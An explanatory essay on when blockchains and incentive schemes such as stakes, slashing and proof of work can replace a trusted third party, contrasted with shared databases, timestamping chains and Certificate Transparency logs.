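# When incentive schemes and blockchains are needed in place of a trusted third party, and when they add nothing

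## What a trusted third party does and what a blockchain puts in its place

A trusted third party is a person or organisation that everyone in a dealing relies on to record, check or settle it, and that could abuse that reliance. Examples include banks, land registries, stock exchanges and notaries. A blockchain, one proposed substitute, is a ledger, an append-only sequence of records that its users treat as the agreed history. Many machines copy it, store it in linked blocks and extend it by common rules. The idea became widely known with the launch of the cryptocurrency Bitcoin in 2009. *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper*, a message to a cryptography mailing list from Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, had announced a form of electronic cash with "no trusted third party". Since then people have proposed ledgers for diamonds, insurance claims, container shipping and solar power, and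 sceptics have replied that an ordinary database would do the job. Who is right depends largely on what the third party was doing.

### Two strangers and an escrow agent

Suppose a buyer in Lisbon agrees to pay a seller in Oslo 100 euros for a second-hand camera. If the buyer pays first, the seller can keep both the money and the camera, and if the seller posts the camera first, the buyer can refuse to pay. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari (2018) named this problem in *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma*, which deals with digital goods. The traditional solution is an escrow agent, who takes the 100 euros from the buyer and pays the seller once the camera arrives.

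Mainelli and Smith (2015), in *Sharing ledgers for sharing economies*, divide the work of a trusted third party into recording, transacting and validating. Recording means keeping the history in case of a dispute, so the agent's books show that the buyer paid in on Monday. Transacting, as they use the word, means preventing double spending, the fraud of selling or spending the same thing twice. While the agent holds the 100 euros, the buyer can't promise them to another seller. Validating means establishing that the thing for sale exists and that the parties belong to the trading community. Locher, Obermeier and Pignolet (2018), in *When Can a Distributed Ledger Replace a Trusted Third Party?*, widen validating to cover any condition on which a deal depends, such as whether a container reached its port. In the camera sale, somebody has to check whether the parcel contained the camera.

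Each of these jobs gives the third party a way to cheat. Mainelli and Smith illustrate this with a story about a ship registrar who takes 10,000 dollars to register a supertanker with only a photograph as evidence, another 10,000 to let the owner sell it to two buyers, and a final 10,000 to rewrite the books before the court case so that only one of them owns it. They also cite Robert Sams's point that the keeper of a central ledger can forge a transaction, reverse a genuine one, or censor one by refusing to record it.

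Theft and closure are cruder ways for a trusted third party to fail. In *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce*, Schwartzbach (2020) gives the example of darknet markets, semi-anonymous online bazaars that mostly hold buyers' money in escrow themselves. Hackers have emptied the escrow accounts of some, and the operators of others have run off with the balance. The authorities seized the best known, Silk Road, in October 2013. Bitcoin exchanges, which also hold their customers' money, have failed in similar ways. According to the law review article *The Distributed Liability of Distributed Ledgers*, Mt. Gox, then the largest exchange, went bankrupt citing hacking losses of 473 million dollars. Bitstamp lost 19,000 bitcoins to a theft in January 2015 and locked clients out of their deposits for nearly a week.

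Most escrow agents don't abuse their position. Schwartzbach grants that reputation, known identities and the threat of legal action have made the big online marketplaces an effective way to trade, though a marketplace that pays everyone correctly can still remove a competitor's products if nobody notices.

### Hashes, signatures and copies

*Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), the usual primer, was written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It describes a blockchain as a combination of parts that are all older than Bitcoin.

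A cryptographic hash function turns an input of nearly any size into a short digest. Changing one bit of the input gives a completely different digest, and nobody has a practical way to find a second input with the same digest. Each block of records carries the digest of the previous block's header, which contains a digest of that block's records. If someone alters an old record, every later digest stops matching, and anyone with an honest copy can tell.

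Digital signatures protect against forgery. Each user has a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone may see. The buyer signs a payment with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

A blockchain also replicates the ledger across many machines in many places, each with a full copy. A new machine downloads its copy from the others. The history stays intact even if one operator or a whole region's network is lost.

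These parts make tampering evident, but they don't stop a buyer from signing two transfers of the same 100 euros, one to Oslo and one to Turin. Both signatures would be valid. Nakamoto wrote in *Bitcoin* (2008) that signatures are only part of the solution, and that most of the benefit is lost if a trusted party must still prevent double spending.

### What consensus adds

A consensus protocol is the set of rules by which separate machines agree on the same records even though some of them may fail or cheat. Yaga and colleagues show why a ledger needs one with an example in which two machines publish different blocks at about the same time, each containing a transfer that the other lacks. For a while, a coin may be spent in one copy of the ledger and unspent in another. Most networks wait for the next block and adopt whichever chain has become longer. Transfers that appeared only in the discarded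 block go back into the queue, so a careful seller waits for several further blocks before shipping the goods.

According to Locher and colleagues, machines that follow the protocol must hold the same sequence of records, except perhaps for the last few. Every record must come from a participant's proposal, and the machines must eventually decide on each position in the sequence. How they meet these requirements depends heavily on who may take part.

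In a permissionless ledger, anyone can become a writer (a participant who helps decide which records are added) without giving a name. Giving each participant one vote would not work, because one cheat could pose as ten thousand participants (a Sybil attack). Permissionless ledgers therefore tie influence to something expensive, such as computing power in Bitcoin's proof of work or deposited money in proof of stake. In a permissioned ledger, an authority or a consortium approves the writers. It knows who they are and can expel them or take them to court, so the ledger can use protocols that are faster and cost less to run.

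The same control also lets the owner or consortium of a permissioned ledger replace any number of blocks, as Yaga and colleagues note. For the same reason, a workshop background paper from NIST (2026) rates such ledgers weaker against censorship. If one company picks every writer, the buyer in Lisbon is back to trusting a company. If five rival banks each run a writer, the buyer needs to trust only that most of them are not colluding, which is a much weaker assumption. Even then, the banks need a reason to do the work. *Permissioned Distributed Ledgers and the Governance of Money* (Auer, Monnet and Shin, 2021) points out that checking transactions is costly and that approved validators can take bribes to certify a false history, so nobody can rely on their records without proper incentives.

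According to Mainelli and Smith, the ledger has taken over two of the escrow agent's three functions, recording and preventing double sales. They expect that the third, validating, may then become the most important thing a third party does.

Some trust also remains inside those two functions. Users still rely on the cryptography, on the people who write the software, and on most writers not conspiring. They also rely on keeping their own private keys safe, since a thief with a stolen key can sign a valid transfer that usually nobody can undo. In February 2025 attackers took 1.4 billion dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, a theft NIST attributes to North Korean social engineering and a compromised supply chain. In the same paper, NIST warns that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could derive private keys from public ones.

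### Cheating as a game

Game theory can explain exactly why the two strangers need help. Suppose the camera is worth 130 euros to the buyer and 70 to the seller, so a sale at 100 leaves each of them 30 better off. Each chooses whether to keep the bargain without seeing the other's choice. Each cell below gives the players' payoffs, meaning what they gain or lose, with the buyer's first.

| No fine | Seller sends the camera | Seller keeps the camera |
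|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | 30, 30 | −100, 100 |
| Buyer does not pay | 130, −70 | 0, 0 |

The buyer does better by not paying, whether the seller sends the camera (130 against 30) or keeps it (0 against −100). The seller likewise does better by keeping the camera whatever the buyer does, so no trade happens. This outcome, the bottom-right cell, is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Both would prefer the top-left cell, but they would both have to change their choices to reach it.

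Now suppose that someone fines each cheat 120 euros, and that the money goes to neither party.

| Fine of 120 | Seller sends the camera | Seller keeps the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | 30, 30 | −100, −20 |
| Buyer does not pay | 10, −70 | −120, −120 |

Each player is now better off keeping the bargain whatever the other does, so the honest trade is the only equilibrium. Economists call such a scheme incentive compatible because following the rules is each participant's best choice. The Independent Institute, an American think tank, gives the everyday example of two children sharing a pie, where one cuts and the other chooses, which gives the cutter an incentive to cut evenly.

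The fine must be large enough to deter both parties. A fine of 80 euros would make the seller send the camera, because keeping it saves only 70, but it would not make the buyer pay the 100. The buyer would take the camera, pay the fine and finish 50 ahead, while the seller lost 70, so no sensible seller would enter the trade. Rewarding each party who keeps the bargain with 120 euros would lead to the same choices as a 120-euro fine, but somebody would have to find 240 euros for every honest sale, whereas nobody has to pay a fine that deters everyone.

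A penalty also can't be collected from someone who has already disappeared. Designers therefore require a stake, a deposit paid upfront that the owner forfeits for misconduct (called slashing in blockchain systems).

Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari design an escrow that relies entirely on deposits. It runs as a smart contract, a program stored on a ledger and run by the ledger's machines. The buyer wants a digital file whose hash is known beforehand. The seller puts down a deposit, the buyer puts down the price plus a deposit, and the seller sends the file in encrypted form. If the buyer accepts, both get their deposits back and the seller gets the price. If the buyer complains, the program decrypts what the seller sent and compares its hash with the known one. If the hashes differ, the seller loses the deposit and the buyer gets a refund. If they match, the buyer loses the deposit and the seller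 gets the price.

Honesty is then the only subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning an equilibrium that holds at every step of a game in which players move in turn. Any deposit above zero is enough, because the contract already holds the price and neither side can take it and leave. The proof covers only selfish players. A spiteful buyer who submits garbage can destroy the payment and both deposits, including their own.

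### Who levies the fine, and on what evidence

The second payoff table assumed that someone fines every cheat and nobody else. Hurwicz (2007) warned against this assumption in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* He observed that the argument sometimes made for calling a Nash equilibrium self-enforcing assumes that players consider only legal moves and that some machinery produces the promised outcomes. Bribing a registrar is an illegal move, so the argument leaves it out. If a court must watch the escrow agent, somebody must watch the court, and so on, seemingly without end.

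Hurwicz did not think the regress was inevitable. Guard 1 can watch the treasure, guard 2 can watch guard 1, and guard 3 can watch guard 2, while guard 1 also watches guard 3. He thought that rewards and punishments might also make self-interested people keep the law. A permissionless ledger attempts a similar circle, in which writers check one another's blocks and the rules pay them for valid ones. Two questions for any such scheme are who levies the fines when nobody is trusted to do so, and who supplies the information on which the fines are based.

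The hash settles the second question for a digital file, but nothing does so for the camera, so Schwartzbach's escrow contract needs an arbiter. The buyer pays the price *x* into the contract. If the camera doesn't arrive, the buyer opens a dispute by staking a wager *λ*. The seller can forfeit, in which case the buyer gets everything back, or match the wager and go to the arbiter, who picks the wrong side with probability *γ*. The winner receives *x* + *λ*, and the loser's wager pays the arbiter.

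An honest seller facing a false complaint should contest it, which requires *x*(1 − *γ*) − *λγ* > 0. A dishonest seller facing a true complaint should give up, which requires *xγ* − *λ*(1 − *γ*) < 0. Together these conditions put the wager *λ* between *xγ*/(1 − *γ*) and *x*(1 − *γ*)/*γ*. For the 100-euro camera and an arbiter who errs one time in ten, any wager from about 12 euros to just under 900 works. At four errors in ten the range shrinks to between 67 and 150 euros, and at five in ten no wager works. (Schwartzbach shows that a coin toss can replace the arbiter, but only under a weaker definition of security.) The arbiter never holds the money and only has to be right more often than wrong, so the parties need to trust the arbiter much less than they would an escrow agent, but they still depend on someone outside the ledger to decide the case.

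An oracle is a person, sensor, company data feed or vote that supplies a ledger with facts from outside it. Smart contracts need oracles because every machine that runs the program must reach the same result, so the program cannot look things up itself and someone must submit outside data as an input. Yaga and colleagues give the example of a purchase paid for in cryptocurrency. Nothing within the network can establish whether the goods were shipped, and a sensor that reports the shipment may be faulty, or a person may lie. This is called the oracle problem. A ledger can guarantee that a report was recorded unaltered but not that it was true, so if a courier's scanner logs the delivery of a box that doesn't contain the goods, every copy of the ledger will still show a delivery.

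## The case for replacing the trusted party with rewards and penalties

The computers that keep a ledger can use its records to check who holds a coin, whether the holder has already spent it, and who signed the transfer, but they can't check what is inside a parcel. Some programmers have argued that people can do without a trusted party in dealings made up entirely of such records, provided the ledger rewards those who keep it properly and makes cheating costly. Their argument begins with what trusted parties cost.

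### Why anyone wants to be rid of the trusted party

In *Trusted Third Parties are Security Holes*, Szabo (2001) adopted a suggestion that security engineers should write "is vulnerable to" instead of "trusts". In those terms, a system with a trusted third party is vulnerable to that party, and somebody has to pay to guard against it.

Szabo's main example is the certificate authority, a company that vouches that a website belongs to the business named on it. The designers of secure web connections had assumed that such companies would exist. Szabo, who had worked on one, says they became by far the most expensive part of the system. Verisign, the leading authority, charged several hundred dollars for a certificate, while the encryption software cost each user a few dollars. Such companies need staff and people to supervise them. Nobody could run a secure website without a certificate, so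 the authorities also decided who could use the system.

The complaint about price is weaker than it was, because Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, has issued free certificates since 2015. But certificates still come from a trusted party that acts as a gatekeeper.

Szabo's position is also narrower than the essay's title suggests. He calls existing third parties such as Visa valuable and expects them to last a long time. He objects to inventing new ones, because building an institution from scratch usually costs more than designing a protocol, and old institutions adapt badly to new kinds of work. He advises designers to estimate the cost of every trusted party at the start, then remove it or spread its job over several machines, only some of which need to work correctly. Sometimes he would accept the vulnerability instead. SSH, a tool for logging in to remote computers,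 uses no certificate authorities, so an impostor could intercept a user's first connection. Szabo knew of no SSH user who had lost their privacy that way.

Objections to trusted third parties in money go beyond cost. Szabo, in *Bit Gold*, objected that the value of money depends on trust in a third party, and pointed to twentieth-century inflations. Nakamoto objected that banks can reverse payments and so have to mediate disputes, which makes very small payments too expensive. Merchants, who fear reversals, also pester customers for information. An electronic mint that checked every coin would prevent double spending, but the whole currency would then depend on the company running the mint. Nakamoto had a political motive as well. Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, quotes an email in which Nakamoto wrote of "a new territory of freedom". The authorities could close Silk Road because it was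 a single marketplace, but it is much harder to shut down thousands of machines that different people run in dozens of countries.

An operator that everyone has to use can also raise its prices. Leshno's *Cryptocurrencies as Marketplaces* (2020) summarises a model he built with Gur Huberman and Ciamac Moallemi of how Bitcoin avoids this. Anyone with a computer may become one of Bitcoin's writers, who are called miners. Each block has room for a limited number of transfers. Users attach whatever fee they like, and miners fill their blocks with the transfers that pay most. A payment company can turn away everyone who won't pay its price, but a miner who did that would leave those fees for the next miner. Fees therefore stay low while blocks have spare room. When a queue forms, each user pays the cost of the delay that their transfer causes to those offering less. This protects users even if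 they have no other way to pay, which is why the three call the system a monopoly without a monopolist.

Leshno also describes the drawbacks of this protection. Fees depend on transfers being delayed in a queue. Bitcoin pays its miners partly in new coins, but it halves that payment roughly every four years, so fees that depend on delays will eventually have to provide all of the miners' income. Adding miners doesn't increase the number of transfers processed, and nothing in the design steers the amount of computing power towards an efficient level.

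### Why open membership brings in rewards

These complaints don't yet justify rewards or fines, because Szabo's remedy of spreading the job over several machines requires neither. Computer scientists had worked out the basic theory for doing this by the early 1980s.

Suppose four banks each run a machine that keeps a copy of the ledger, and one of the machines may fail or lie. The faulty machine may never answer, so no machine can wait for all four votes, and each has to act on three. Any two groups of three machines share at least two members. At most one of those two is faulty, so at least one honest machine belongs to both groups. An honest machine doesn't vote for two conflicting records, so two conflicting records can't both collect three votes. With only three banks, each machine would have to act on two votes, and two groups of two may share only the faulty machine, which can vote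 for conflicting records in the two groups.

In general, if *f* out of *n* machines may be faulty, each machine acts on *n* − *f* votes. Two groups of that size share at least *n* − 2*f* machines, and that overlap must be larger than *f* to be sure to include an honest machine. So *n* must be greater than 3*f*, meaning fewer than a third of the machines may be faulty. Budish observes that a company can use a bound like this to decide how many spare servers to buy.

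The calculation depends on knowing *n*, and a Sybil attack inflates that number. If one cheat adds nine machines to the original four, the rule for thirteen machines tolerates four liars, but the cheat has nine. Nakamoto pointed out that one vote per internet address would fail in the same way.

Bitcoin's proof of work counts votes by computing power instead of by name. Miners try one number after another until the hash of their block begins with enough zeros. Each additional zero bit doubles the average number of tries, but anyone can check the answer with a single calculation. Using ten names instead of one doesn't let a miner make more tries per second. Miners vote for a block by building the next one on top of it.

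Nakamoto calculated how much safety this gives a seller who waits. An attacker with 10 per cent of the computing power has less than one chance in a thousand of undoing a payment five blocks deep. To get the same assurance, the seller has to wait for 24 blocks against an attacker with 30 per cent, and for 340 blocks against one with 45 per cent. An attacker with half the power or more will eventually catch up, however long the seller waits. Even then, the attacker can only take back their own recent payments. They can't spend other people's coins or create coins from nothing, because honest machines reject such blocks.

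But someone has to buy the electricity. If volunteers do, they will probably spend little, and an attacker only has to outspend them. An open ledger has no owner to pay the miners, no record of their names, and no way to make a bank transfer, so it can pay them only in a coin that exists in its own records. In Nakamoto's design, the first entry in every block creates new coins for the miner who produced it, and the miner also collects users' fees. The ledger needs a token because anyone can become a miner and because paying miners is not supposed to depend on an outside institution.

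Once the writers work for money, it matters whether honest work pays better than fraud. Nakamoto imagined a greedy attacker with more computing power than all the honest miners together, who could use it either to steal back payments or to earn more new coins than everyone else combined. Nakamoto argued that earning new coins ought to pay better, since fraud would undermine the system in which the attacker's own wealth is held, but claimed only that the incentive "may help encourage nodes to stay honest".

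Budish thinks that Nakamoto should have put incentives at the centre of the security argument. Among known machines it makes sense to ask whether fewer than a third are faulty. In an open system the attacker can buy whatever share is needed, so one has to compare what that share costs with what the attack would bring in. (Budish's own comparison makes this kind of security look very expensive.)

### Losing a reward and losing a deposit

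Proof of work punishes cheats only by leaving them unpaid. If the other miners ignore a dishonest block, its maker has wasted the electricity but keeps the machines and can try again with the next block. *The blockchain folk theorem* (Biais, Bisière and colleagues, 2018) gives a rough estimate of how large a payment must be to make cheating worthwhile. In its example, one of fifteen equally powerful miners could cancel a payment in the latest block by producing the next two blocks alone. The attempt will probably fail, and the miner gives up honest earnings in the meantime. At Bitcoin's 2018 reward of 12.5 coins a block, it was worth trying only for payments above about 375 bitcoins.

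The threat of losing rewards doesn't deter an attacker who expects to succeed, though. The *Technical Overview* in eth2book, a handbook on the Ethereum blockchain, points out that a majority attacker collects every block reward on the rewritten chain, so a successful attack costs essentially nothing.

Proof of stake makes a real fine possible, because the rules can slash the deposits of its writers, called validators. Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, proposed an early version in *Slasher* (2014), which he presented at the time as a tool to keep in reserve rather than a plan for Ethereum. He explained the reasoning more fully in his 2016 essay *A Proof-of-Stake Design Philosophy*. Validators earn a modest return for locking up their money, but the penalty for an attack is hundreds or thousands of times larger than the reward for good conduct. Buterin measures security in money.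 For example, a block has a billion dollars of security if nobody can get an equally final conflicting block accepted without forfeiting a billion dollars.

Ethereum treats a block as final once validators with two-thirds of the stake have signed for it. If two conflicting blocks both became final, the stake behind them would add up to four-thirds of the total, so validators with at least one-third must have signed both. If the total stake is nine billion euros, the signatures would identify cheating validators with at least three billion euros at stake.

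Let *S* be a single validator's stake, *G* the gain from cheating, and *d* the chance that the ledger detects the offence and takes the stake. If the validator keeps the gain even when caught, cheating brings in *G* and costs *dS* on average, so honesty pays better when *dS* > *G*, or equivalently *S* > *G*/*d*.

Suppose a participant can gain 10,000 euros by cheating but forfeits a stake of 20,000 if caught. If the ledger catches eight cheaters in ten, a cheater forfeits 16,000 euros on average and ends up 6,000 worse off. If it catches one in ten, the average loss is 2,000 and cheating yields a profit of 8,000. At that detection rate, the stake would have to exceed 100,000 euros to deter cheating.

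This is why slashing works best for offences that leave proof in the ledger. *Automated Penalty Institutions on Staked Blockchain Networks* (Alston, Bugge and Lehr, 2025) lists the three that Ethereum punishes most severely: proposing two blocks at the same time, signing two statements about the same span of transactions, and signing a statement that overlaps an earlier one. Two contradictory signatures prove the offence, so *d* is close to one as long as somebody submits them. A validator who lies about the contents of a parcel leaves no comparable proof.

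Higher stakes also have drawbacks. Software faults can make an honest validator sign twice, and the ledger cannot distinguish this from fraud. Suppose a validator with 100,000 euros at stake has a one in 500 chance each year of losing it by accident, and could earn 4 per cent on the money elsewhere. The network has to pay this validator more than 4,200 euros a year to keep them, before equipment costs.

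Ethereum deals with part of this problem by fining each offender more when more validators commit similar offences in the same period, as Alston and colleagues describe. A lone validator among hundreds of thousands has almost no chance of rewriting the chain's history, so a single double signature is probably a mistake, while many at once suggest a conspiracy or one person operating many validators. Validators who merely go offline lose much less. The network also delays withdrawals of deposits, since a cheat could otherwise withdraw the money before being fined.

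A majority of validators could try to protect themselves by refusing to record the evidence against them. Budish, with Andrew Lewis-Pye and Tim Roughgarden, has proved that for a broad class of open protocols, including Bitcoin's, no rule can take an attacker's capital without also taking capital from honest participants. For another class, including Ethereum's proof of stake, such a rule is possible only under added conditions. So Buterin's billion dollars of security depends on those conditions, and no comparable security is possible for Bitcoin.

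Slashing may also be less essential than its advocates think. Alston and colleagues, whose research the Ethereum Foundation funded, studied the hundred largest cryptocurrency networks and a few others, and found that some of the stake-based networks have no automatic penalties. Reputation may partly take the place of penalties there. Even on Ethereum, firms that run validators for other people advertise that the network has never fined them, although the system was designed to work without names.

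### Who needs which remedy

When people say that the parties to a deal "can't trust each other", they may mean that some of them are malicious, that they are self-interested, or that nobody knows who they are. Each of these conditions needs a different remedy.

A malicious participant will lose money to do damage, like the spiteful buyer who burns their own deposit in Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari's escrow. Fines don't stop such a person, but spare machines do, as long as the malicious ones stay below the bound. A self-interested participant cheats only when cheating is profitable, so a large enough fine is the right tool. Ordinary votes and punishments fail against an unidentified participant, who can lose one name and come back under another. Sztorc (2017), in *The Oracle Problem*, calls this "free resurrection". Votes then have to be weighted by a scarce resource, and any fine has to come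 out of money already deposited.

The conditions also occur separately. For example, a bank knows the identity of a malicious systems administrator who resents it, and a newspaper seller does not know the identity of a harmless stranger who pays in coins. An open ledger must handle all three conditions at once, and its deposits deal fully with only one of them. Budish raises the case of an attacker who wants the cryptocurrency to collapse. Someone who has bet on a fall in its price may be willing to lose a deposit.

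The argument for rewards and penalties starts from open membership. If the members are known, it fails at the first step, because everyone can look up the number of members, *n*. This gives the useful converse that a system with known members doesn't need incentives on these grounds.

| Who writes the records | What they have to guard against | What is enough |
|---|---|---|
| People who trust one another | Mistakes and broken hardware | A shared database with backups |
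| Known, self-interested parties within reach of the law | Cheating for profit | A database, contracts and an audit |
| Known parties who mistrust one another and have no operator they all accept | An operator who favours itself, and a minority that lies | Fault-tolerant consensus among them, without a token |
| Unknown parties who come and go | All of the above, and fake identities | Consensus weighted by work or stake, with rewards and penalties built in |

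The departments of one hospital belong in the top row, and a supermarket and its suppliers belong in the second. If a supplier alters a delivery record, the supermarket can sue. The threat of a lawsuit deters cheating like the 120-euro fine in the camera sale, but nobody has to program it. Parties who expect to trade for years may not even need a contract.

Five rival banks that refuse to let any one of them keep the books have a good reason to use a consensus protocol, but they can do without a coin. Auer and colleagues are right that the banks need a reason to check transactions and refuse bribes, but a consortium knows who its members are, so it can pay them by bank transfer and fine them under its own rules. Budish describes the result as, in essence, a well-designed append-only database that uses cryptography to prove that nobody has tampered with past entries. The linked blocks are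 useful for that, but mining and staking are unnecessary.

The table covers only the people who write the records, not the customers. Banks can serve millions of customers they don't trust using an ordinary database, because customers can only submit requests. People who propose a blockchain often mistakenly conclude that the ledger needs a token because its users are strangers, even when, say, three known companies would write all the records.

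The argument for incentives is strong in the bottom row. If writers must be free to join without permission, and no court or company may back the ledger, no known design works without a scarce resource and some form of payment.

### Whether payment is enough to produce one history

Even in the bottom row, rewards may not be enough. Many people assumed that profit-seeking miners would always settle on a single chain. Biais and colleagues call this assumption the blockchain folk theorem (unrelated to the folk theorem about repeated games) and test it with a model in which every miner is rational, wants only money, and chooses which existing block to build on.

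Miners receive their reward in the coin of the branch they work on, and they hold it for some time before they sell. (Bitcoin doesn't let miners spend a reward until a hundred more blocks have followed.) The crucial assumption is that the reward sells for more when more miners are active on that branch at the time of sale, and for nothing if the seller is alone there.

If each miner expects the others to extend the longest chain, a miner who builds elsewhere produces a block that nobody follows and earns nothing for it. Every miner therefore extends the longest chain, as Nakamoto intended, and earns the most they can.

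Now suppose that some signal, which needn't mean anything, leads each miner to expect that the others will go back three blocks and start again from there. A miner who stayed at the old end of the chain would then work alone and earn nothing, so each miner's best choice is to go back, and the expectation comes true. The miners who made the three abandoned blocks lose their pay, and the payments recorded in those blocks come into doubt. Nobody gains from the switch, but staying and going back are both equilibria of the same game, with the same rewards.

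The model also allows for lasting splits. A miner who has earned a lot on one branch and hasn't sold yet has a reason to keep that branch alive, because leaving it would lower the value of those earnings. If miners differ enough in what they have earned, most may move to a new branch while a minority rationally stays behind. This only happens when miners are large enough to affect the value of a branch, as they were in January 2018, when ten pools (groups of miners who work together) had about 95 per cent of Bitcoin's computing power.

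Something close to the self-fulfilling case happened on 11 March 2013. A fault made miners running version 0.7 of Bitcoin's software reject a block that miners running version 0.8 accepted, and the two groups went on building separate chains. The 0.8 chain was longer, so under the longest-chain rule everyone should have followed it. Instead, the developers and the larger miners discussed what to do in a chat room. The operator of BTC Guild, one of the largest pools, said the pool could put the 0.7 chain back in the majority by itself, and then did so. The split lasted eight hours. Miners abandoned more than 24 blocks, some of them BTC Guild's own, and in the first hours the price of a bitcoin fell from about 48 dollars to about 36.

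The rewards only gave the miners a reason to agree with each other and didn't determine which chain to agree on. A few people who knew each other settled that in a conversation, overriding the rule that was supposed to determine it. The episode can still be read as a success, since everybody wanted a single chain and got one back within a day. BTC Guild may also have acted from self-interest, if it expected the 0.7 chain to win anyway.

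In 2016, Ethereum's participants failed to agree on a single ledger. After an attacker diverted money from TheDAO, an investment fund that ran on smart contracts, most participants adopted a version that undid the transfers. Others rejected the change and kept using the old version, now called Ethereum Classic. In January 2018, Ethereum Classic had about 5 per cent of Ethereum's computing power, and its coin was worth about 3.5 per cent as much as Ethereum's.

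Biais and colleagues prove that bad equilibria exist, but not how often to expect them, and open ledgers have survived their splits so far. Bad equilibria remain possible under proof of stake, which Ethereum adopted in September 2022. Slashing can stop a validator from signing for two branches at once, but the validator still has to guess which branch the others will choose. On a private ledger, a central authority can announce which branch counts, but users then depend on that authority.

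## The case that a trusted operator is nearly always available and cheaper

Blockchain sceptics think most customers of banks and stock exchanges are right to depend on a central authority. They think that for almost every proposed use of a blockchain, some organisation could keep the records more cheaply and also correct mistakes. Their case is partly about software and partly about law, and one part can be right where the other is wrong.

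### What remains when a few companies run the ledger

In 2015 many banks wanted a blockchain but not Bitcoin, because they wanted something they could control and didn't want to publish their transactions. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, responded with *“Private blockchain” is just a confusing name for a shared database*, a post on the blog of the university's technology policy centre, CITP. He asked what makes a private blockchain better than an ordinary replicated database, since its writers are known and it doesn't need mining.

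Narayanan granted that signatures and linked hashes add some security, but banks could have adopted them long before Bitcoin. They had never had much reason to learn the techniques and agree on a standard, and the excitement about blockchains got them talking to each other. Narayanan thought it clumsy to start from Bitcoin's software and remove whatever a bank doesn't need, but saw nothing very wrong with it.

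Gideon Greenspan agreed in a comment under Narayanan's post that a private blockchain is just a shared database, even though he sells software for private blockchains, but he added that the sharing is the interesting part. In November 2015 he had published a checklist, *Avoiding the pointless blockchain project*, which later reappeared as Coin Center's *Do you really need a blockchain for that?* He wrote that anyone whose needs can be met by an ordinary database would be "insane to use a blockchain", because the established products have decades of testing behind them.

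Greenspan's checklist first requires a shared database that several organisations write to. They must mistrust one another, in the sense that none will let another change the entries it owns, and they must have some reason to avoid an intermediary. Their transactions should also depend on one another. For example, if Alice pays Bob and Bob uses the money to pay Charlie, nobody can check Bob's payment without seeing Alice's. A project that does not meet all of these conditions should use ordinary files or a central database, perhaps with copies for those who only need to read it.

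The condition about intermediaries rules out the most projects, since people who all use the same bank already have a gatekeeper. Greenspan accepts lower cost, faster work, automatic reconciliation, new regulation or the inability to find a suitable gatekeeper as reasons to do without one. He then asks who backs the assets. If a ledger lists somebody as the owner of ten bonds, an institution still has to hand them over, and the owner needs to know whom to sue if it doesn't.

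In *There's No Good Reason to Trust Blockchain Technology*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2019) goes further than either of them. He reserves the word blockchain for systems with a public ledger, open participation in consensus and a currency, and calls private ones "completely uninteresting". He also says that every blockchain application he has examined could have had the same security without a blockchain. He doesn't list the applications, so this claim rests on his experience as a practitioner.

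### Tamper evidence without consensus

Long-standing work supports the claim that tamper evidence needs no blockchain. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) starts from the inventor's laboratory notebook, whose sewn, numbered pages make it hard to insert an entry later. The paper aims to give the same protection to digital files, which anyone can alter without leaving a mark.

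The simplest timestamping design is a company that keeps a dated copy of every file. The company would then see everyone's secrets and need a lot of storage, so customers instead send only a hash of each file, and the company returns a signed certificate containing the hash and the date. The company could still put a false date on a friend's file, so to prevent that, each certificate also includes data from the one before it.

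Suppose a designer gets certificate 501 from a timestamping company on a Tuesday morning, then later bribes the company to date another drawing to that same morning. The new certificate would have to fit between 501 and 502, but the customer who holds 502 already has a signed document linking it directly to 501. The company can't date a drawing to next week either, because that would require data from requests it hasn't received. It can cheat only by forging a chain of certificates longer than the most suspicious checker would follow.

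Haber and Stornetta also describe a version with no company. The hash of the file determines, in effect at random, which *k* other users must sign and date it. If a fraction *ε* of users would lie for a forger, the forger has to try about (1/*ε*)^*k* versions of the file to find one for which all the signers are accomplices. With half the users corrupt and 80 signers, that is about 10^24 versions. If nine in ten users are corrupt, the same protection takes roughly 530 signers.

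A company called Surety has sold time-stamping on these principles since 1995. It prints a weekly digest of its chain in *The New York Times*, so rewriting the chain would mean altering newspapers in thousands of libraries. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) points out that customers must still trust Surety not to turn them away, and the newspaper to last and to print the same digest for every reader.

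The largest system of this kind is used to monitor the certificate authorities that Szabo complained about. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and forged a certificate for Google's websites, which they used to impersonate Gmail to users in Iran. Google engineers responded in 2013 with Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs to which anyone can submit certificates. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that runs some of the logs, counts more than 17 billion certificates logged since then.

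According to the project's guide, Certificate Transparency, an authority sends a preliminary version of each certificate to several logs before issuing it. Each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate, usually within 24 hours. Chrome and Safari require at least two such promises before they accept a certificate. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on up to a single root hash, which it signs. With this structure, called a Merkle tree, proving that one certificate is among a billion takes only about thirty hashes. Independent monitors download the logs, check that nobody has deleted or changed an entry, and tell website owners about certificates they didn't order.

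None of this requires a coin, mining, or agreement between the logs. The operators are known organisations, and browser makers stop accepting a log that misbehaves or fails by accident. According to Cloudflare, a single bit flipped by faulty hardware has been enough to disqualify a log. This strictness has a drawback, since only six organisations were running logs in April 2025 and losing one or two would have put the system at risk.

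Someone also has to check the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service. All twelve appeared in the logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, from outsiders. *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (Cloudflare, 2025) reports that Cloudflare's monitor ignored certificates for numerical addresses, that staff couldn't keep up with the volume of alerts, and that the company hadn't switched on alerts for all of its domains. Fina said it had made the certificates for internal tests, and Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused them.

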